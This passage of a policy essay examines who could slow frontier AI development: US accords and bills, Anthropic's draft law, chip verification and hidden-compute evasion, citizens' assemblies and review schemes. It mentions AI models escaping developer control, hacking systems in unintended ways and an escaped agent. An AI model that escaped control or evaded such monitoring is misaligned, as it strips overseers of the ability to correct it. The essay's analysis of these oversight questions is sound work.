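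Those laws let a judge order a company to stop an unfair practice. But private plaintiffs have to show that they have already lost money or property because of it, which is difficult when the main harm is a future catastrophe. The judge would also have to say which models count as the most advanced and when development could resume. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chief scientists disagree about how to measure that, and they have far more data than a court would.

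### Washington's voluntary approach

Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers share safety test results with the government, and Donald Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that 17 months later, on 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. That same month, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. Officials evidently thought they could stop a release without waiting for Congress, which has not passed a law defining when they may do so.

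Trump has little interest in using his power to slow all frontier AI development. He answered the September calls for a slowdown by insisting that the United States had to win. According to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*, former vice president Kamala Harris called for federal oversight and international agreements instead.

The administration's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

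1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

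The companies' recent accidents shaped the accord's wording. It says controls should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). But a company could comply fully with the accord and still train new models as fast as it liked. The outside auditor reports to the company's board, which decides what to do.

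The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and reports that the signers read it very differently. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both readings are fair. Outside auditing and board oversight would be real improvements at a company that lacked them, but they don't solve the problem Amodei wrote about in September, that each company has to worry about the others' speed.

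### Who could block a model under a federal law?

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Its cosponsors include Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and would place heavier duties on larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

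Anthropic was meanwhile showing lawmakers its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

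Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

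A power that applies only when disaster is imminent is nearly useless for controlling the pace of AI development. Suppose a model is harmless itself but would help a company build a dangerous one within a year. A delay at that stage would give researchers time to prepare, but the government couldn't order one because it couldn't show that disaster was imminent. By the time it could, the company might have been using the dangerous model in-house for months.

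Anthropic understandably wanted a judge involved after losing twenty days of sales to a decision by officials in June. Hashim thinks that experience explains the draft, and quotes Mowshowitz's complaint that the company fears enforcement against itself more than a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. A court hearing protects companies from a vindictive official, but it takes time. Congress could allow a short emergency halt and require a court to confirm or lift it within, say, two weeks.

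The draft also left the choice of evaluators largely to the companies. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators under such a system to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act would set standards for evaluators. Hashim still prefers some parts of Anthropic's draft, including its provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

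Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Companies want one set of rules, and some lawmakers think a patchwork of state laws would hold back American innovation. Opponents worry that Congress will replace the state laws with something weak. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that an early draft of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws for three years. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a thousandfold in three years, so a national law would need regular updating. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

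Anthropic's draft went beyond the FRONTIER Act with wording meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order restricting frontier development. If Congress had passed that wording, the November suit by Public Citizen and others might have had little chance.

Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, also said that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a draft bill shows lawmakers what a company is asking for, so offering a weak one as a starting point was a bad sign.

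Amodei proposed much more in his November principles. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one in-house. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. The government could block releases and "internal frontier training/deployments" that posed an unacceptable risk, through a well-defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. The remaining principles cover embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and the overall rate of progress.

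That would give officials powers that the existing laws in the table lack. At least in outline, it also drops the October draft's requirement for proof of imminent harm. "Unacceptable" could mean almost anything until a bill defines it, and Amodei hasn't published one.

The most restrictive bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Banning precursors makes sense if superintelligence would be too dangerous to regulate once it existed. But a broader list of traits would outlaw more of the AI that is useful, which is Reason's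 objection. In November Casar described a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. This narrower ban is much closer to Amodei's speed limit, and the two camps might be able to agree on it.

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has called AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto any regulation that passed. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber (290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes), so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety. A law that requires audits and incident reports therefore looks possible in 2027, but one that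 lets officials stop a training run looks unlikely while Trump is president.

### What other countries want

Any American law would leave Chinese companies free to continue, so many supporters of a slowdown want an agreement between the two governments. According to Open Magazine, China responded to the September debate by promoting international cooperation and rejecting the idea that AI governance is a contest that others must stop China from winning. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, but it has not offered to slow its own companies down.

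Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while denying it chips and chip-making equipment, blocking Chinese companies from using American data centres remotely and cracking down on distillation. Chinese officials might see a joint slowdown on those terms as a request to stay in second place. American officials could offer to relax some export controls in exchange for inspections, but Amodei opposes relaxing them.

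The two governments have agreed on one practical measure. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could keep one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. It wouldn't limit what anyone builds, and companies would have to notice their own problems before those could be reported. OpenAI took two months to notice its own.

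A larger group has made broader but vaguer promises. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the document has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The countries that signed could not slow the development of the most advanced AI by themselves, because most leading companies are American or Chinese.

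On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Arms treaties usually take longer. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, began talks on medium-range nuclear missiles in 1981 and signed a treaty in 1987. At the current rate measured by METR, AI agents' time horizon would grow about tenfold in the year Guterres proposes. The United States also opposes this approach. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected centralised international control of AI.

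### How would each side know that the other had slowed down?

Neither government is likely to slow down for long unless it can check that the other is doing the same. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it. The 1987 missile treaty worked better because American inspectors watched the gate of a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors watched the gate of a factory in Utah. Missiles are too big to carry past an inspector unseen, but an AI model fits on a few hard drives, so inspectors would have to start by checking the chips.

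Inspectors would start by counting advanced AI chips. Very few companies can make these chips or the special memory they need, so inspectors could record serial numbers at the factory and follow each chip to its buyer. They would also need access to factories in China, whose companies increasingly make their own chips. Export controls make the count harder by encouraging this production, because American officials can't count chips that China makes for itself at the point of sale. Chips sold before the agreement would need a separate search.

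Next, inspectors would check where the chips are. A trusted computer can send a chip a message that only that chip can answer, because the answer requires a secret key built into it, and time the reply. A signal in fibre-optic cable covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 400 kilometres away by cable. A cheat can delay the reply to make a chip look farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel.

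Satellites can find large undeclared data centres. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 chips use 140 megawatts. A site that size needs a substation and rows of cooling equipment, which are visible in satellite photographs. A site with 1,000 chips uses 1.4 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary office building or factory.

Inspectors then have the harder task of learning what the declared chips are doing. Pre-training a large model usually takes thousands of linked chips that constantly exchange data, while a small group of chips can answer customers' questions. Monitors on the cables between groups could therefore let a data centre serve customers but keep it from pre-training a frontier model. Reinforcement learning can look very much like serving customers from outside, because the model spends much of that training producing answers for a program to score.

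Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a closer check. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a full record of the training. Inspectors would pick chips at random and repeat short stretches of the recorded work to see whether they got the same fingerprints. They could do this on computers that both sides trusted, without taking the model away. If a share $f$ of the chips are doing hidden work and inspectors check $k$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is

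$$1 - (1-f)^k.$$

If 1 percent of chips are being used to break an agreement, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. But inspectors can only check chips they know about.

The table shows what a secret site could do if each chip were about as fast as Nvidia's H100, a 2022 model, and performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Hidden chips | Power needed | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
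|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 1 month | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 days | 1 month |

According to Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If so, a country that hid 10,000 chips could train something comparable in less than ten months, provided it also had Anthropic's methods and data. To prevent this, inspectors would have to find a site of that size within months, though they wouldn't have to find every stray chip.

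### What inspectors can't see

Research into better training methods is very hard to detect, because a researcher can have an idea at a whiteboard, test it on a few chips and send it to a colleague in one message. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that better methods had been halving the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months. At that rate, a limit on training compute fixed today would, in four years, allow models that would take 64 times as much compute to train with today's methods. To hold capability steady, governments would have to halve the limit every eight months or restrict research.

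Inspectors need to find a secret site before it produces anything dangerous. Suppose they would need six months to find a site with 10,000 chips, and training a dangerous model took 10²⁶ operations. Training would take about nine and a half months, so the inspectors would have about three and a half months to spare. After eight months of improvements in training methods, the same model would take only 4.8 months to train, and the inspectors would arrive too late.

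Gains in reliability are especially hard to detect by monitoring large training runs. A program that makes an agent check its own work, or a better set of tools, can make long tasks much more dependable without such a run. A treaty could slow improvements to the underlying models, but each country would have to trust the other to limit many of the other improvements. Restricting research would be more thorough but much more intrusive, because governments would have to decide which papers people could publish and which experiments they could run. That would be easier for a state that already watches its scientists closely than for a democracy.

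### A ceiling or a slower climb?

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. Countries would also prepare for emergencies, protect whistleblowers and negotiate over an international agency to enforce the ban. A single number is relatively easy to write into a treaty and hard to dispute later. But it treats every training run above the limit as dangerous and every run below it as acceptable, and the limit becomes looser as better methods let developers build more capable systems with the same compute.

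Supporters of strict compute limits admit that the limits would have serious drawbacks. People would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections might leak secrets. An agency able to enforce the limits everywhere could also become a tool for authoritarian control. Supporters accept these drawbacks because they think racing to superintelligence is worse, so the case for a strict cap depends on that judgment.

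The AI Futures Project's Plan A also depends on an international agreement, but it aims to slow AI down instead of holding it under a fixed ceiling. If both countries adopted the minimum shares of compute that the group proposes for customers and for safety research, people could keep using AI widely while models improved gradually, and governments could change the pace as they learned more.

That flexibility would be hard to negotiate and harder to check. Inspectors would have to tell safety research from capability research in a rival's laboratory, which American inspectors might struggle to do even at American companies. Every change of pace would require a new negotiation, and each side would suspect the other of favoring its own companies. A compute cap would be simpler to inspect, because inspectors would need to determine how big a training run was, not what it was for.

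The collapse of either kind of treaty would be dangerous because chips would have piled up while it was in force. A cap on chip production would reduce that danger, but it would also leave fewer chips for customers and bring Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands into the talks.

The two governments could test ways to verify a limit before agreeing to one. Each could let the other's inspectors into a single data centre, for instance, to see whether they could tell training models from serving customers without learning anything secret. If the inspectors failed, neither side would have given up any progress in AI. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government in July to support the development of such verification tools, which it could do without China's consent or a decision to slow down.

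## Who ought to set the pace?

The executives who run frontier AI companies are best placed to slow the technology today, followed by a US president who has threatened to punish them if they try. The power to slow AI does not by itself give any of them a good claim to decide.

Four tests help to judge who ought to set the pace. Whoever does so should understand AI systems well enough to notice when the systems are becoming dangerous. They shouldn't profit from what they decide. The people who would live with the consequences should be able to overrule or remove whoever is in charge. And whoever is in charge has to be able to act while it still makes a difference.

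| Candidate | Understands the systems | Independent of the profits | Answers to those affected | Can act in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives and boards | Best of all | No | Mostly to shareholders | In hours |
| Third-party risk assessors | Well, with enough access | Only if someone else pays them | Barely | In days, if they have the power |
| National regulators | Unevenly | Usually, but politicians can lean on them | Through elected leaders | In days to months |
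| Elected legislatures | Poorly | Partly | Yes, but only to their own voters | In years |
| An international body | Through expert panels | Yes, but not of governments | Through governments | Slowly |
| Citizens' assemblies | As far as experts can teach them | Yes | They resemble the public, but nobody can vote them out | In months |

The first two columns conflict, because most people who understand frontier models well work for the companies that sell them. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Altman's view that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people having agency. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. A board can in principle overrule a chief executive, but when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave and Altman was back within a week.

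Outside assessors are more independent, though how much depends on who pays them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up and funding a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate testing and incident reports. They modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin points out that the brokers' body works because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that the AI companies' version has no such overseer.

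Regulators can be independent of AI companies without being neutral about how fast AI should advance. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, is investigating several AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Trump has also put him on a task force that manages the government's relations with those companies. One of the commission's officials said, "We need to win this SI [superintelligence] race absolutely."

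Congress answers to voters, but only to about 4 percent of the people a global catastrophe would affect. The UN's scientific panel has a wider membership and was quick to publish its brief on the Hugging Face incident, two months after OpenAI's disclosure, but it can only advise. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has had inspectors for decades, can report a country to the Security Council but can't shut down a reactor.

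None of the candidates passes every test, but they don't all have to do the same job. Experts have no special claim to decide how much risk to accept, because that is a question about values. Whether a particular model exceeds that risk is a technical question, which a legislature would answer badly. The best arrangement is probably for people accountable to the public to set the acceptable level of risk well in advance, and for independent specialists who can act within days to judge whether a model exceeds it.

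### What the public wants

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from this year.

| Poll | What respondents agreed with | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Companies should stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety | 77 percent | not published | not published |
| Economist/YouGov, October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71 percent | 82 percent | 59 percent |
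| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 64 percent | 76 percent | 54 percent |
| Fox News, January | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59 percent | 64 percent | 54 percent |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | Companies should stop or slow down | 55 percent | 68 percent | 41 percent |

The Quinnipiac and CBS polls, taken less than two weeks apart, both asked what companies should do, but their results differed by 22 points. Quinnipiac's question included a reason to slow down and an end point, while CBS's included neither. This difference probably explains much of the gap, and it suggests that a slowdown tied to safety checks would be more popular than an open-ended one. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop altogether, compared with 12 percent in the CBS poll.

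None of those five questions covered who should decide. Austin cites another Quinnipiac result, that 86 percent of Americans would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Those figures are more than two years old, but they may help explain the appeal of the word "independent". Few respondents will have weighed a two-month delay against a two-year one, and Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, warns that polls give only broad indications of what people would think of particular proposals.

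### An assembly for the whole world

A citizens' assembly is meant to find out what people think after they have had time to learn and argue. A lottery selects members who together resemble the population. They hear from experts, discuss a question in small groups and make recommendations. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, call for an assembly on frontier AI that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

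Landemore and Tang see a race between companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. Fear of China is the companies' best excuse for resisting rules, so ending the race between the countries would weaken the case for the one between companies. They compare both races to a stag hunt, a problem that goes back to Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at their post, but if one of them runs off after a hare, the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and goes for the hare only if he stops trusting the others to stay.

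If that is the right comparison, nobody has to force the hunters. They need assurance that the others are staying put. The two-company example with a 40 percent chance of disaster has this structure. A company that paced earned $10 billion if its rival also paced and $2.4 billion if the rival raced, while a company that raced could expect $8.4 billion or $6.6 billion. If $b$ is the chance that the rival paces, pacing is the better bet when

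$$10b + 2.4(1-b) > 8.4b + 6.6(1-b),$$

which means $b$ has to be above about 72 percent. Suppose the company starts at 60 percent, and a witness who is right nine times out of ten reports that the rival is pacing. Its confidence rises to 93 percent and it paces. If it suspects that the witness would have given the same report whatever the rival was doing, its confidence stays at 60 percent and it races.

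Landemore and Tang therefore ask for verification and a witness whom all sides believe, a role the assembly would fill. Embedded evaluators are a start on verification, but the companies bring them in and set the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival government has little reason to be reassured.

This is the least convincing part of the proposal. Ordinary people can't inspect a data centre, so the assembly would depend on evaluators for its facts, and if the Chinese or US government doubted the evaluators, it would doubt the assembly's findings too. Chinese members might also not feel free to contradict their government. An assembly could more plausibly judge whether the thresholds were acceptable and whether the evaluators had been free to report what they found.

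The obvious objection to a global citizens' assembly is that it would be too slow. In French-speaking Switzerland, an assembly of 40 people met in November 2025 to discuss AI, and *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) published its 20 proposals in February. At the current rate measured by METR, agents' time horizon nearly doubles in three months, and a global assembly would take much longer to organise than a Swiss one.

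Landemore had already conceded in August that there may not be time for the ideal process. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, suggests building it in three tiers:

1. AI chatbots that already reach about a billion people a month would ask users what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. This could produce a draft statement of principles within months, with regional differences left visible.
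2. People would then discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems running the meetings.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts. The United Nations would convene it.

If time runs out, the world will at least have the draft. The weakness is that the fastest tier relies on the companies whose pace is in question, and on models with unusual values. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. She replies that many early constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. That is a fair defence of an imperfect draft, though the correction often took more than a century.

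Critics also doubt that an assembly would know enough. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing technical failures, which takes specialised knowledge and may involve information too dangerous to share, and to handling emergencies, which often need a quick response. It accepts that they can develop sound norms about safety and responsibility.

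Landemore replies mainly that the central question, what AI is for, isn't technical. In an October episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Landemore (2026) argued that elected officials, technical experts and companies should not settle AI's purpose and limits by themselves. Some evidence suggests that the public can contribute usefully. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them, and in some areas it was less biased than the standard model. In 2024 Taiwan texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent AI-generated adverts. Tang recalls that 447 people then deliberated at tables of ten, and an idea went forward only if its supporter persuaded the other nine.

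Those examples concerned what AI systems should do. The right length for a delay, however, depends heavily on how productive safety research is, and even specialists disagree about that. An assembly could reasonably decide that a 5 percent chance of catastrophe is too high, but it would know no better than anyone else whether meeting a lower limit would take two years or seven.

The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners cite. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to favourable chip supplies. That threat is weakest against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

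Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe a permanent assembly of this general kind, which exists in outline and whose organisers were starting with climate change. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign aims to bring citizens' deliberation into international talks on AI, and the Social Science Research Council points to the 2027 AI summit in Geneva as an opportunity to do this.

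### Who can say no?

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether anybody could say no, rather than how fast is too fast, and they don't ask anyone to slow down. By their definition, people have control if identifiable people or institutions can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action while that can still change the outcome. Those people or institutions must also be held accountable if they fail to act. An evaluator who can warn and publish but can't stop anything doesn't have control in this sense.

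They want every AI developer, investor, regulator and business user to answer three questions in public:

1. Which people in the organisation have the power to refuse, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that choice, and what power do they have if they object to it?
3. What will the organisation do if AI systems start producing new ones too quickly for people to check?

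An answer counts only if it contains four things: a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested. A company that has never tested its stop can say so. Proponents of this test find the number of decisions changed after a challenge most informative. The number of stops is ambiguous, because frequent stops might mean vigilant supervision or careless work beforehand.

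The third question involves the two clocks. One measures the time from the start of training until a model is ready for release, and the other measures how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review that it defined in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues worry about what they call review debt, which arises when a company starts the next model before anyone has dealt with the open questions about the last. They don't claim that the review must take less time than getting the model ready for release.

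A review backlog can grow quickly. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months, and its only review team needs four months for each. The team finishes reviewing the first model in month 7, four months after it was ready. It finishes reviewing the fourth in month 19, seven months after it was ready, and by then the company has finished two more. Each company would therefore publish a rule saying which checks it must complete before its next big step. The clocks show that reviews are falling behind, and the rule determines when the company has to wait.

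A company could publish all this next week without anyone's permission. The later stages are harder. A contract would give a supervisor inside each company the power to stop a short list of actions, such as a training run above a set size or letting agents work outside a closed test environment. The supervisors would be paid from a common fund supported by all the companies, so that no company paid its own supervisor. Eventually a law would replace the contract, because a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from a contract.

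Publication alone would give nobody outside a company any power, and naming individuals could make them too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge the risk of excessive caution with the example of a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They propose judging decisions by whether they were reasonable at the time, not by how they turned out. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies keeping records of their decisions.

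A regulator with the power to stop a company may not use it. Switzerland's financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its broad powers over the bank, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Other dangerous industries settled long ago who has to prove that a product is safe. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective. The FDA can also halt a trial. The rule was weaker in 1960, when a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the U.S. market by repeatedly sending the application back for more data, which restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but in very few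 Americans. In 1962, Congress required companies to get FDA approval before selling a new drug.

Caution about drugs also does harm. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 US drug law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, although critics replied that the number had begun falling before the law passed. Patients who die waiting for a drug are harder to identify than the victims of a bad one, so regulators have a reason to move too slowly. The people now deciding the pace of AI mostly have a reason to move too fast.

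A manufacturer must show that a new type of aircraft meets safety standards before airlines can fly it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground the whole type. But the FAA let Boeing's staff do much of the checking on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, in March 2019, and the FAA followed two days later. The 737 MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months, and Boeing put its costs at more than $18 billion. The episode is a good argument for giving more than one authority the power to block a product.

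Reactor operators need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order a plant to close. In 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. No accident had occurred, but the plant stayed closed for about two years. Elected politicians can be more drastic. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany's parliament voted to close all the country's reactors. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly through air pollution from the coal plants that replaced the reactors. Parliament had a better democratic claim to decide than any regulator, but its decision may have caused more deaths than it prevented.

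In all three industries, inconclusive evidence counts against the company. With frontier AI, whoever wants to stop usually has to prove the danger. The acceptable risk also differs greatly. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is equivalent to a risk of less than one in a million over a month of continuous flying. The AI Futures Project's example of a 1 percent monthly cap is more than 10,000 times as high. The group calls this cap "enormously high" but doubts that companies could easily meet even that.

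### An agent that works alone for a week

Suppose a company finds that its new agent completes week-long tasks without supervision 99 percent of the time. Under the half-life model, that agent would have a 50 percent time horizon of

$$h = \frac{40 \text{ hours}}{0.0145} \approx 2{,}760 \text{ hours},$$

or well over a year of one person's work. Today's best agents manage about a week at 50 percent. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, an agent like this is about 22 months away, at least on tasks as tidy as METR's.

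| | Present arrangements | A supervisor with a stop | A cap on assessed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would learn of it? | Staff, executives, and any evaluators whose agreement covers it | The supervisor too, before the company acts on it | Several outside assessors too |
| Who could object? | Staff, the board, and evaluators in a report | Also a named challenger whose pay doesn't depend on the answer | Also the assessors, through their risk estimates |
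| Who could stop in-house use? | The chief executive or the board | The supervisor, if the contract lists it | The government, if the average estimate is over the cap |
| Who has to prove their case? | Whoever objects | The company | The company |

At present the agent would probably be used first for the company's own AI research, where a week of unsupervised work is worth most. A regulator would have no release to block, and the public might not hear about it until months later. An employee who objected would be arguing against a 99 percent success rate, which would be very persuasive to the people deciding whether to go ahead. But that rate is weak evidence of safety, because it doesn't show what the agent would do if it had a harmful aim.

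Under the scheme that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, a senior person would have to sign the decision, and the record would show who had challenged it and what they said. The agent would have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date. A supervisor's team of six would need five weeks to examine 300 of the agent's week-long jobs if each review took half a working day. Anthropic's 14-day wait would be too short for that, but Amodei's 60 days would be enough. The scheme suggests that a supervisor could stop large training runs, releases of very capable models and agents working outside a closed environment. That list doesn't cover an agent doing AI research inside a closed environment, so the contract would have to name that use as well.

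With a cap on risk, the assessors would estimate the danger of the company's next step. They might put it at 3 percent for the coming month if the agent helped to design its successor, and at 0.6 percent if it worked only for customers and needed approval for anything irreversible. With a cap of 1 percent, the company could sell the more reliable agent immediately but would have to keep it out of AI research until there was better evidence of safety. This works only if assessors can tell a 3 percent risk from a 0.6 percent risk, and nobody has shown that they can.

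The assessors would have no special right to choose the 1 percent figure. A legislature could set it, perhaps after asking a citizens' assembly how much risk people would accept and for what benefits. Twenty-two months is long enough for the assembly to meet and the legislature to vote, provided they start before a company has the agent and therefore a reason to argue for a higher number.
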